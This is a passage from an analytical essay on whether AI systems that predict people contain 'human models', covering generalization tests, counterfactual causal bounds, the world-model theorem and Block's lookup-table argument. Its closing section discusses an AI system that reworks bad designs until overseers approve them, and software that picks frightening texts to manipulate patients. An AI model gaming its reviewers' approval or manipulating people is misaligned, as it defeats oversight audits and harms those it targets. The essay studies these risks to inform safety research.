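The best-known tests of networks that predict people do not meet the stricter standard. New headlines reuse the words of old ones. Centaur's magic-carpet task kept the rules of the spaceship version, and Centaur still had access to each person's earlier choices. Manning and Horton's random games were all derived from one game. Language models are especially hard to test because their training text probably includes many descriptions of peepholes, blindfolds and people who think nobody is watching. Even altered false-belief stories keep much of the familiar wording.

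ToMnet came closer when it made predictions about agents that had not seen objects being swapped, because no objects had moved during its training. But the agents were simulated, and their mazes were otherwise like those in its training.

A stricter test for a response predictor could use a phone setting with an invented name. One set of training documents would explain that the setting hides incoming texts until the evening, without mentioning how anyone reacts. Another would record patients' replies to texts, without mentioning the setting. The system would then have to predict when patients with the setting on will reply to a text sent in the morning. To predict evening replies, it would have to combine what the setting does with what it has learned about patients, since the name never appeared alongside anyone's behaviour in training. Even then, a sceptic could say that the system had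 learned only that delayed texts get delayed replies. Andrews makes a similar point about goggles that stop their wearers from doing things.

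## Counterfactual accuracy: what the same person would have done otherwise

A test of counterfactual accuracy concerns something that never happened, such as how a patient who ignored message A would have reacted to B, whereas tests of transfer and of new combinations compare a forecast with a later event. Answering correctly seems to require information about the patient as well as the messages, which makes this test an attractive way to distinguish a human model from response statistics.

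### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

- **Association** is about what one observation suggests about another. An example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
- **Intervention** is about what happens if somebody acts, for example how many patients will respond if the clinic sends B to everyone.
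- **Counterfactual** questions ask what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, given what did happen.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an imaginary drug to show how far apart the answers can be. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors give it mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people have.

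| Level | Patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | As the doctors treated them | 74% | 32% |
| Intervention | Everyone | 25% | 40% |
| Counterfactual | Untreated patients who died | 2% | 0% |
| Counterfactual | Untreated patients who survived | 11% | 100% |

Treated patients survive more often, but giving the drug to everyone would cause more deaths. The counterfactual rows show that the doctors chose well, because the drug would have saved very few of the untreated patients who died and would have killed most of the untreated patients who survived.

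Bareinboim and colleagues could fill in every row because they had written the structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on other variables and on background factors. For the clinic, the central equation would be

response = f(message, u)

where u stands for everything about the patient and the moment that affects the response. To answer an intervention question, we fix the message and average over all values of u. For a counterfactual question, we keep only the values of u that fit what happened (the patient got A and ignored it), then change the message to B and work out the response.

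### The table already answers intervention questions

The clinic's table contains causal knowledge about the messages in it, even though it contains nothing like a human model. The bandit algorithm chooses messages without using any information about the patients, so the patients who received B don't differ systematically from those who received A, except in when they enrolled. The 12% in B's row is therefore an estimate of what would happen if the clinic sent B to everyone. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives multi-armed bandits as the machine-learning example of the intervention level.

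The estimates need some care because a bandit algorithm uses the data so far to decide how much more to collect on each message. Suppose the clinic sends message A, whose true response rate is 10%, to ten patients. It drops A if nobody responds, which happens 35% of the time, and otherwise sends it to ten more. The average estimate of A's rate would be 8.3%, because the clinic collects more data after a lucky start, which pulls the estimate back toward 10%, but not after a start with no responses. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) describes this downward bias for common bandit algorithms, and *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) warns that standard methods can also find differences between messages too often when there are none.

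*Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes two statistical remedies, reweighting the data and using confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the experiment stops. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) gives a reweighting method for algorithms whose assignment probabilities are known, as the clinic's are.

### What the table leaves open

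Even perfect estimates would not settle what individual patients would have done. There are four possible kinds of patient: those who would respond to both A and B, only to A, only to B, or to neither. Let s be the percentage who would respond to both. Since 10% respond to A and 12% to B, the other percentages must be

only A = 10 − s

only B = 12 − s

neither = 78 + s

No percentage can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 10. The share who would respond to B but not to A can therefore be anything from 2% to 12%. The two extremes look like this:

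| Kind of patient | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would respond to both | 10% | 0% |
| Only to A | 0% | 10% |
| Only to B | 2% | 12% |
| To neither | 88% | 78% |

Suppose a clinic's table shows that 10% of patients respond to message A and 12% to message B. Two different populations could produce that table. In population 1, everyone who responded to A would also have responded to B, so switching everyone from A to B would gain two responses per 100 patients and lose none. Personalizing the messages would add nothing, because B alone reaches everyone whom either message can reach. In population 2, nobody who responded to A would have responded to B, so the same switch would gain 12 responses per 100 patients and lose 10. Sending each patient the message that works for them could raise the response rate to 22%.

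Statisticians call the share of people who would respond only to B the probability of necessity and sufficiency. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) explains that frequency data alone cannot determine it, even when nothing distorts the comparison between groups.

The gap can be even wider. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that leaves the survival rate at 50%. In one version of their example, the treatment affects nobody, so a patient who took it and died would certainly have died anyway. In the other, it saves half the patients and kills the other half, so a patient who took it and died would certainly have lived without it.

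### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that such examples are typical. For almost every structural causal model, data from one level do not determine the answers at a higher level. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Answering counterfactual questions therefore requires knowledge beyond the results of experiments.

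If the clinic sent each message to a million more patients, it could estimate the two response rates to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the share who would respond only to B could still be anywhere from about 2% to about 12%. The response rates determine this share exactly in some cases, such as when everyone responds to B and nobody responds to A, but these cases are rare in practice.

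Counterfactual knowledge is still possible under the theorem, but some of it has to come from assumptions about how the data arose. A language model may have learned such assumptions from the many texts in which people explain what they would have done and why. These assumptions may be right, but no one can confirm them from the clinic's response rates.

### What could narrow the gap

Information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose the clinic has equal numbers of younger and older patients. Among the younger ones, 16% respond to A and 8% to B, while among the older ones, 4% respond to A and 16% to B. At least 12% of the older patients must then respond only to B, so the range for the share of all patients who respond only to B shrinks from 2–12% to 6–12%. *Causes of Effects* (2021) shows how to narrow such ranges further with a diagram of what causes what.

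Watching what people choose can help too. *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) describes how a combination of experimental and observational data can sometimes reduce the range to a single number. Suppose the clinic lets another group of patients pick which message they receive, and 22% respond. Only 22 − s percent of patients would respond to either message, so s must be zero and the clinic must be dealing with population 2. (This assumes that being able to choose doesn't itself make people more responsive.)

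The clinic could also send the same patients text A one month and text B another. If those who respond to A nearly always respond to B, population 1 is more likely. But a patient may be busier in the second month, or the first text may change their reaction to the second. Repeated messages show how a person tends to react, which may differ from how they would have reacted to B on the day they ignored A.

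Assumptions about mechanism help most. If B is A with an extra sentence that discourages nobody from responding, then nobody responds only to A, and exactly 2% respond only to B. But this assumption is about how people react, and it would be false if some patients resent being made to feel guilty. A human model could help the clinic judge whether such an assumption is plausible.

### When an effect holds in another population

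Assumptions about mechanism also determine when an experimental result applies elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if researchers can carry it over from an experiment to a population they can only observe. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark the places where the two populations differ. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes three such diagrams, which would translate to the clinic as follows:

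- **The new town has a different mix of ages.** The clinic reweights its results by age, as it did for the retirement town.
- **The new town has the same ages but different records.** Suppose the clinic records only whether patients have an email address, as a rough sign of age, and older people in the new town are more likely to have one. Reweighting by email address would introduce an error. The original 12% for B applies unchanged.
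- **The message has a different effect on an intermediate step.** Suppose 60% of the original patients open B and 20% of those respond, which gives 12%. If only 40% open it in the new town, and those who do are otherwise similar, the forecast is 8%.

An effect is transportable if researchers can rewrite its formula so that the differences between populations enter only through quantities measurable without a new experiment. If people in the new town care less about delaying others, the step from reading B to responding has changed, and the clinic will generally need a new experiment there.

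Andrews and colleagues measured how well predictions carried over between groups, while transportability theory explains when they should. A system that represented which steps depend on local phones and which depend on human motives would be able to identify which results to adjust. But this information is about interventions, and a system could correctly forecast the response rate in every town without distinguishing population 1 from population 2.

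### Tests on language models and digital twins

A language model can simulate the same person in both conditions of an experiment, which no experimenter can do with a real person. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as one of the biggest advantages of simulated survey respondents, since subtracting one answer from the other gives an effect for each individual. But the subtraction measures an effect on the model, and Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that even an infinite number of predictions would not reveal the effect on real users unless further assumptions held.

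The simulated person may not even stay the same when the situation changes. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that an intervention can change the population a model implicitly simulates, even when the written descriptions of people are fixed. For example, if the prompt says that a patient was offered a free taxi, the model might simulate someone who is poor or disabled. Its answers with and without the offer would then describe different people, so the difference between them would not be a counterfactual effect.

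Good predictions of answers do not guarantee good predictions of effects, as Batistoni and colleagues found with vaccination. A twin that rates every answer 20 points too high still gets the effect right, because the error cancels when the conditions are compared. A twin that is 5 points too high in one condition and 5 too low in the other predicts the answers more accurately but gets the effect wrong by 10 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes Perkowski's formal version of this argument, in which errors specific to a person cancel but errors specific to a condition do not.

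*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none. Three small, now outdated models received each participant's profile and predicted their beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental action on scales from 0 to 100.

| Method | Typical error for a person's answer | Typical error for an average effect |
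|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regressions trained on human answers | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted answers almost as accurately as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error correlated at only 0.10. Li and Ji then showed the models real answers from similar participants, which made their predicted answers more accurate but their predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For action, Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

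The models also seemed to predict people's actions from their beliefs. Belief and action correlated at 0.11 among the human participants and at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern.

Li and Ji compared average effects. Zhu and colleagues came closer to individual differences by asking which kinds of people reacted more strongly to the treatments in their foreign-policy experiments. They compared GPT-4o's simulated participants with real ones on 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic. The conclusions matched in 91 cases (84%), but in all of these neither the people nor the simulations showed a significant difference. In the other 17, a difference appeared only among the people (6 cases)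 or only in the simulations (11).

A forecaster who always answered "no difference" would have been right in 102 of the 108 cases, or 94%. The human data may also have contained few real differences, since about five of 108 comparisons should look significant by chance alone. The study therefore gives no evidence that GPT-4o can predict who reacts more strongly, and only weak evidence that it can't.

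A richer description of each person does not remove the problem. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) reports a test on two experiments about organ donation and green energy, each with 600 participants from Twin-2K-500. Some participants had to opt in and others had to opt out. GPT-5.4 read about 127,000 characters on each participant and predicted their choice under both rules. Its estimates of the average effect were substantially biased in both experiments. Nobody could check its estimates for individuals, because each participant had faced only one rule.

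### Scoring with one outcome per person

Researchers can still score predicted effects for groups. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, recommend replacing each person's response with a transformed outcome:

Ỹ = Y × (T − π) / (π × (1 − π))

Here Y is 1 if the patient responded and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if they got B and 0 if they got A, and π is the probability of getting B. If π is one-half, a response to B counts as 2, a response to A counts as −2, and no response counts as 0. These numbers make no sense as effects on any one person, but their average over a group is an unbiased estimate of the group's average effect. Among the clinic's older patients, the average would be about 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, the true advantage of B.

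The clinic can then compare two predictors by their average squared distance from Ỹ, where lower is better. Suppose one predicts that B has a 2-point advantage for everybody, while the other correctly predicts 12 points for older patients and −8 for younger ones. They would score about 0.440 and 0.430. The clinic would need about 700 patients for this difference to be twice its standard error, or about 18,000 if the effects for older and younger patients were only 2 points above and below the average instead of 10. Gao and colleagues describe the method but report no results for treatment effects.

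This score measures only predictions of the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics, which is still an intervention question. A predictor that described population 1 would get the same score as one that described population 2.

The bounds can rule out some predictors. If a predictor implied that 15% of patients would respond to B but not to A, the clinic could reject it, because the share cannot exceed 12%. With the results for younger and older patients, the clinic could also reject any predictor that implied a share below 6%. It would need other evidence to judge predictors that implied a share between 6% and 12%.

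Researchers can also build artificial data in which they know every answer, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with ToMnet's simulated agents. *ICare-DT* (2026) describes such a test for a model that forecasts the condition of intensive care patients. The model's average error for treatment effects was 0.021, compared with 0.213 for comparing treated and untreated patients directly. But always predicting no effect had an even lower error, 0.017, because 71% of the true effects were exactly zero. Success on artificial patients also shows little about real patients unless the artificial ones work in the same way.

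### Does counterfactual accuracy mark the line?

Counterfactual accuracy is close to what people usually mean by understanding somebody. A predictor can pass a transfer test by forecasting group averages well, but for a counterfactual it has to predict how the same person would have responded to a different message. The clinic's table doesn't allow this, because it contains nothing about a person that could stay the same when the message changes.

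However, a table can produce counterfactual answers if one assumption is added. Suppose the clinic's staff assume that B would put off nobody who responded to A. They can then work out that, of every 100 patients, 90 ignored A and 2 of those 90 would have responded to B. This answer is correct if the assumption is true. The software still contains only six counts, so the knowledge of people comes from the staff, much as a similarity rule can supply a forecast for message D.

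A more serious difficulty is that different human models can make the same predictions about everything the clinic has measured. In one possible model, some patients are ready to book and almost any reminder will prompt them, which leads to something like population 1. In another, some patients respond to dates and others to the thought of delaying somebody, which leads to something like population 2. Both models could predict 10% for A and 12% for B. At least one of them must be badly wrong about individuals, but both are human models in the sense used here, so a wrong counterfactual answer does not show that a system lacks a human model.

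Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that some critics, including the statistician Philip Dawid, have questioned whether counterfactual statements are meaningful. If a patient's response on a given morning is partly due to chance, there may be no fact about what they would have done with the other text, only a probability.

This makes counterfactual accuracy the most demanding of the three tests and the hardest to check. The clinic would get its best evidence by sending the same patients several different messages. If patients who respond to B also respond to other appeals about delaying people, but not to dates, that would support the model behind population 2. These are ordinary predictions about what particular people do next, so the clinic can check them.

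## Whether generalization proves that a model is present

The second premise of the argument for the line is that a system that predicts people well beyond the cases it learned from *must* share structure with them. The experiments so far can make it more or less likely that a system contains a human model, but showing that shared structure is necessary would take a mathematical proof. The closest result is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals has learned a predictive model of its environment, and that anyone who can set it goals can recover this model from its choices.

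Richens and colleagues point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often cited for a similar conclusion, shows only that under strong assumptions the best controller always reacts to the same situation in the same way. A device that did the same thing in every situation would also fit that description.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats the world as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the world then moves to a new state with certain probabilities, called transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues make four assumptions about the world and the agent:

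- There are finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one the world is in.
- Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities never change, and they depend only on the current state and action.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and never picks one at random.

A goal is a state to reach, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can form chains, such as getting a patient to book, then attend, then bring a relative. The length of the chain is the goal's depth. The word "or" can join several chains into one goal.

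For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ (delta) is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

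|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent gets better or as the goals it can handle get longer. When p is 12% and the depth is 2,001, the estimate is within 1.0 percentage point of p for a perfect agent, and within 3.2 points even when δ is 0.9. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If one patient in 1,000 reacts to a message by leaving the clinic, the error at that depth could be as large as the probability, so a very capable agent might still treat the reaction as impossible.

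### Recovering a response rate from an agent's choices

Suppose the environment is a single patient who either has an appointment or does not. Each time the patient gets message B while they have no appointment, they book one with a probability of 12%. Once the appointment has passed, they are again without one. The agent can send message A or B, and we want to infer the 12% from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

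We give the agent a goal that it can reach in two ways:

- Send B first. Then, of the next 25 times the patient gets B while having no appointment, at most k lead to a booking.
- Send A first. Then, of the next 25 such times, more than k lead to a booking.

The first message does not count towards the 25. It only commits the agent to one of the two outcomes, and nothing the agent does later can make that outcome more likely than chance allows. A perfect agent therefore picks the more likely outcome.

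| k | At most k bookings | More than k bookings | First message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% | A |
| 1 | 18% | 82% | A |
| 2 | 41% | 59% | A |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | B |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | B |

We raise k until the agent first sends B, which happens at k = 3, the median number of bookings in 25 tries. We then subtract a half and divide by the number of tries, which gives 2.5/25, or 10%. With 1,000 tries, the agent first sends B at k = 120, and the estimate is 11.95%. Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces the full set of transition probabilities.

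An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it can pick an outcome only half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, which would give an estimate of 6%, 10% or 14%.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates. But these agents planned with an explicit, built-in model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find a model that is there. Only the proof supports the claim that other capable agents must have one.

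### One-step goals, randomness and hidden states

The theorem does not cover an agent that optimizes only the next outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability. For example, software that always sends the message most likely to get an immediate click needs only to get the order of the response rates right. It would send message B whether the rates for A, B and C were 10%, 12% and 8% or 50%, 60% and 40%.

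The clinic's bandit algorithm stores counts from which anyone can calculate the rates, even though they can't be inferred from its preference for B. The result for one-step agents therefore shows that they don't need a model, but they may still have one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make some choices at random, provided their failure rate is below one-half. The limit is needed because an agent with no information about the patient could choose its first message by tossing a coin and reach the goal about the 25 tries exactly half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. With a δ of 0.2 and 1,000 tries, the error for a 12% rate is guaranteed to be at most 1.6 points, compared with 1.1 for an agent that never randomizes.

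Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We could offer the agent a choice between one booking at the first try and a run of failures. A perfect agent would prefer 16 failures in a row to the booking, but the booking to 17 failures. We could infer from these two choices alone that the rate lies between 11.8% and 12.3%.

The extension to hidden states is stranger. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. The agent has to bet correctly on events it will never see, and as Cifuentes notes, it can reach a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the true probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long, since the proof relies on an agent that wanders at random until it returns to the right state.

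### People as the environment

A hypothetical program could get patients to book, bring a relative, change clinics or stop phoning, in whatever order someone asked for, and do nearly as well as possible every time. It would be much closer to what the theorem covers than a system that optimizes one click. But human audiences violate most of the theorem's assumptions.

Patients' beliefs and desires are hidden. Cifuentes's extension would apply only if somebody set goals such as "the patient trusts the clinic" and could check whether the agent had reached them. In practice the clinic can check replies and bookings, and an agent that is good at producing these may need to know only what leads to them.

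People also change, so the tenth copy of a reminder does not have the same effect as the first. We could include the number of past reminders in the patient's state, but then the patient would never return to an earlier state, and the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other. Some other changes are just as permanent, such as getting vaccinated or blocking the clinic's number.

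Also, no one can try the same message 25 times on the same patient under the same conditions. The agent could spread the tries over 25 similar patients, but the procedure would then give the group's average rate, which, like the clinic's table, doesn't show how patients differ.

Even if patients met every assumption, the recovered model would contain what the clinic's response table already records, such as that a patient without an appointment books 12% of the time after getting B. A short program could use the table to calculate the chances of each outcome and make the right bets. So in a small enough world, the theorem's "world model" is a response table. It would be a human model only if the states included things like trust, or if the agent tracked such things to cope with a world too large for a table.

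Transfer to new populations can also be evidence of causal knowledge that success with new goals does not require. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier result by two of them, which showed that agents able to adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned what causes what. That takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar environment. Suppose that in one town, trusting the clinic and opening its texts always go together. An agent could reach any goal there without knowing which of the two leads to the other, but it would need to know in a town where a new phone setting hides the texts.

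The theorem also does not establish that the agent uses a model, as Richens and colleagues stress. An agent could pass the procedure with a list of the first message for each k (A, A, A, B, B and so on). We could recover the rate of 10% from the list, though no part of it stands for a rate. People use the term "world model" in many ways, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that on some views even a rule for choosing actions implicitly contains one. Here, a human model has to stand for something about people and help produce the predictions.

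### A table with an answer for everything

The list of first messages is a small version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that could hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour. Programmers first write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

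Block argued that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He concluded more generally that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every situation, including situations that never arise, and only one of them might be intelligent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present the example as a decisive objection to purely behavioural tests for a mind.

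A table for the clinic would have a row for every text message anyone could write, with the correct response rate in each row. It would predict reactions to a guilt appeal from a dentist or a request to give blood as well as any human model could. Accurate predictions about everything therefore do not logically require a human model.

But the giant table would not be generalizing, because it has a row for every one of these messages, even a text that no patient has ever received. Block's example shows that perfect prediction does not prove that a model is present. It leaves open whether generalization would prove it, because generalization concerns cases for which the system has no stored answer.

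### What a limited memory rules out

Generalization would be little help in showing that a model is present if we could never tell whether a system had stored the answer. Block considered the objection that his machine, which stores all its replies in advance, could not exist, because on a rough estimate an hour's conversation could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine needed only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He added that the laws of nature might allow it, for instance if matter could be divided without limit.

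Size matters much more if we treat a test as evidence. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses it to argue that a conversation test can rule out memorization in practice, in three steps:

1. Ask questions drawn at random from all possible questions. Suppose the system answers at least 75% of them sensibly. If it could handle less than half of all possible questions, the chance of such a good result would be below e^(−k/16) for k questions. This is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.
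2. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so a table that covered half of them would need exponentially more memory for longer ones.
3. Physics limits the information in the universe to about 10¹²⁰ bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so even this much memory could not hold a reply to every conversation of much more than 400 characters.

On the same estimate, there are about 10⁴⁸ plausible text messages of 160 characters, or roughly one for every hundred atoms in the Earth. No real system has a row for each, so a predictor that did well on a random sample of them would have to produce most of its answers in some other way.

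This also lets us define "unseen" without knowing the training data. If there are far more possible cases than a system could store answers to, most of them must be unseen for it, whatever it was trained on.

The sample has to come from the whole range of cases, though. Thousands of headlines from one publisher are a narrow selection, and a system could do well on them with far less than general ability. Readers also have to trust that the questions were chosen at random. Shieber compares this to a rigged demonstration, which can convince an audience even though the tester has asked only what the machine was prepared for.

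Ruling out memorization does not rule out shortcuts. The rule based on message length, for example, takes up almost no memory and gives a number for every text.

### Containing the information and being organized as a model

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that even Block's table is as stupid as it looks. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that nobody has to write the entries by hand. If cognitive science eventually produces a working computer model of a mind, software could convert that model into a table, much as programmers already make programs faster by calculating results in advance. The table would then be an optimized version of the model, and McDermott thinks we should attribute to it whatever mental states we would attribute to the original. In his view, people underrate the machine because they look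 at the trivial program that searches the table and forget the table.

Suppose a program predicts patients' reactions by representing how much each patient trusts the clinic, what they want and what they believe. An engineer runs it on every possible patient and text, stores the results in a table and deletes the program. The table gives the same predictions. It also contains information about trust, since a statistician could infer from patterns in the rows that patients behave as if trust mattered.

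Unlike the original program, the table has no part that stands for trust. If patients heard that criminals were sending fake texts, the engineer could lower one number in the program, and it would compute the consequences. In the table, the engineer would have to rewrite an enormous number of rows and would need another source to know what to write. The table contains the information without being organized as a model. Because the table and the program make identical predictions, comparing those predictions cannot reveal this difference. An experimenter has to change something inside the system and see whether many predictions shift together in a sensible way.

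As a claim about minds, McDermott's argument is hard to dismiss, because an answer calculated in advance may be no less a product of thought. It is weaker as a claim about human models in our sense, because each row of the table represents only one reaction to one text.

The difference between the two kinds of organization is also a matter of degree. If the engineer merged rows that always change together, the table would get shorter and the merged entries would begin to act like inner states. The psychologist Andrew Whiten replaced 30 links with 11 through the same kind of merging. Real networks have limited memory and must compress what they learn, so they probably lie between the two.

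### Two identical networks with different histories

Generalization is also a problematic line because whether a case is unseen depends on how the system was trained as well as on the system itself. Suppose engineers train one network only on reactions to vaccination texts and another on reactions to both those texts and requests to give blood, and by an extraordinary coincidence the two end up with identical weights. Both correctly predict how people will react to a new campaign for blood donors. This is transfer to a new domain only for the first network, because the second was trained on cases of the same kind.

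The two networks are the same inside and will always make the same predictions about everyone. A human model is supposed to be something inside a system, so either both networks have one or neither does. But if having a human model meant being able to generalize, the first network could have one without the second.

Block similarly argued that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing would be just as simple.

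The best reply is that generalization is *evidence* of a human model, not what makes something a human model. Similarly, a teacher learns little about a student's understanding from a perfect score if the student saw the exam in advance, but the student may still understand the subject perfectly well.

How strongly a perfect score supports the presence of a human model depends on whether the network has seen the cases before. Suppose a network gets ten out of ten yes-or-no predictions right. A network with a human model that is right 90% of the time would do this with a probability of 35%. A network that has only memorized past answers would always do it on cases it had seen, but on unseen cases it would have to guess and would succeed about 0.1% of the time. A perfect score therefore favours the human model by about 350 to 1 if the cases were unseen, but favours memorization by nearly 3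 to 1 if the network had seen them.

By the same arithmetic, a network whose shortcut is right 80% of the time, on seen and unseen cases alike, would get all ten right with a probability of 11%, so the perfect score favours the human model by only about 3 to 1. Unseen cases are excellent for detecting memorization but poor for detecting a good shortcut, unless the experimenter picks cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Jung and An did this with videos whose length gave no clue.

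Block had a general objection to turning tests into definitions. If we define intelligence as passing a certain test, it is absurd to ask whether something that passed is really intelligent, or whether something that failed did so for an unrelated reason. If we treat generalization as evidence of a model rather than the definition of one, we can sensibly ask both questions about models. But we then have to drop the "must" from the second premise. Broad and accurate prediction makes it likely that a system shares some structure with people, and how likely depends on which alternatives the tests have excluded.

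If a company does not publish a large language model's training data, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a given success was transfer. The language model still either contains a human model or does not, and experimenters can look for one without knowing the training history, for example by changing an inner state or swapping one person's record for another's.

### When a genuine model fails

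If generalization is only evidence that a model is present, failure to generalize is only evidence that one is absent, and often weaker evidence. This is clearest with theories that everyone agrees are models. Newton's law of gravitation led Le Verrier to Neptune, but when he used it to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, he predicted a planet that does not exist. Newton's law is still a model of gravity, though an inaccurate one so close to the Sun.

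Theories of choice fail in the same way. The specialist model that did little better than guessing when a third option was added is still a theory of how people learn from rewards, though a narrow one. Prospect theory predicts choices between lotteries with prizes far outside its data, but it cannot predict how much money someone will give a stranger. It would be odd to conclude from that failure that it contains no model of people.

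A system can also have a model and use it badly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have learned a great deal about its environment but make mistakes in planning. It would then fail at many goals, and their procedure might not recover what it had learned, though probes of its inner states might. Block adds that an intelligent being could fail a conversation test because it is paralysed or does not think that showing its intelligence is in its interest.

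It therefore makes more sense to ask what a system has a model *of*, and how widely that model applies, than to ask whether the system generalizes. One way to find out after a failure is to give the system a little data from the new domain. Suppose the clinic's predictor does badly in a new town because people there care less about delaying others. If it represents that motive, it should be able to use replies to one guilt appeal to correct its forecasts for all other guilt appeals, whereas if it has only learned which phrases work, it will have to relearn them one at a time. Popov's ban on refitting would rule out this test, because it counts any adjustment to the new task as a failure.

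## What the line implies for keeping human models out of AI systems

Researchers who want to build AI systems without human models first have to decide what counts as one. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) uses a broad standard, under which a network that predicts people's approval is a human model whether or not it passes any of the three tests. Whether that standard is too broad depends on which danger the researchers want to avoid. Their two main concerns are that human models make an AI system's work harder to check and make manipulation easier.

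### Human approval as an audit

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Officials test the system on invented cities and look at its designs before anyone builds anything. If the system has a lot of information about transport and little about people, a design that looks good to the officials probably is good. But a system that also has information about what officials approve of may have found a design that only looks good.

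Suppose two systems each produce good designs 80% of the time, and officials approve 90% of the good designs. Officials approve only 10% of the first system's bad designs, so an approved design from that system has a 97% chance of being good. The second system uses a predictor of approval to rework its bad designs until officials approve 90% of those too, though they are still bad. An approved design from this system has an 80% chance of being good, the same as before officials reviewed it.

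Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. Officials who reject flawed designs and then repair the system may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They think it is much weaker than in-loop optimization, where the system itself selects for approval as it works. Suppose one in 1,000 flawed designs would fool the officials. If they reject and repair 20 times, they have about a 2% chance of encountering such a design. A system that checks 10,000 flawed designs against an accurate predictor of approval will almost certainly find one.

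The clinic's bandit algorithm lies somewhere between the two. It selects messages automatically, but it has to try each one on real patients, and it can choose only among texts that somebody wrote. If message C falsely claimed that unvaccinated patients would lose their doctor, and this frightened many of them into booking, the algorithm would send C to nearly everyone. A response predictor connected to a text generator could compare a million drafts before any patient saw one, and pick out targets among patients who joined yesterday. (It might also exploit the predictor's errors instead of people's weaknesses, as the revised advertisements at Meta began to do.)

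Even crude predictions can spoil an audit. If officials tend to approve longer reports, a system that has learned only this can pad its reports. The concern about audits therefore depends on how accurately the system predicts approval for the designs it considers, not on how it makes those predictions. For this purpose, Kumar and Garrabrant are right to include approval predictors without any further test.

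### Manipulation and what a system knows about people

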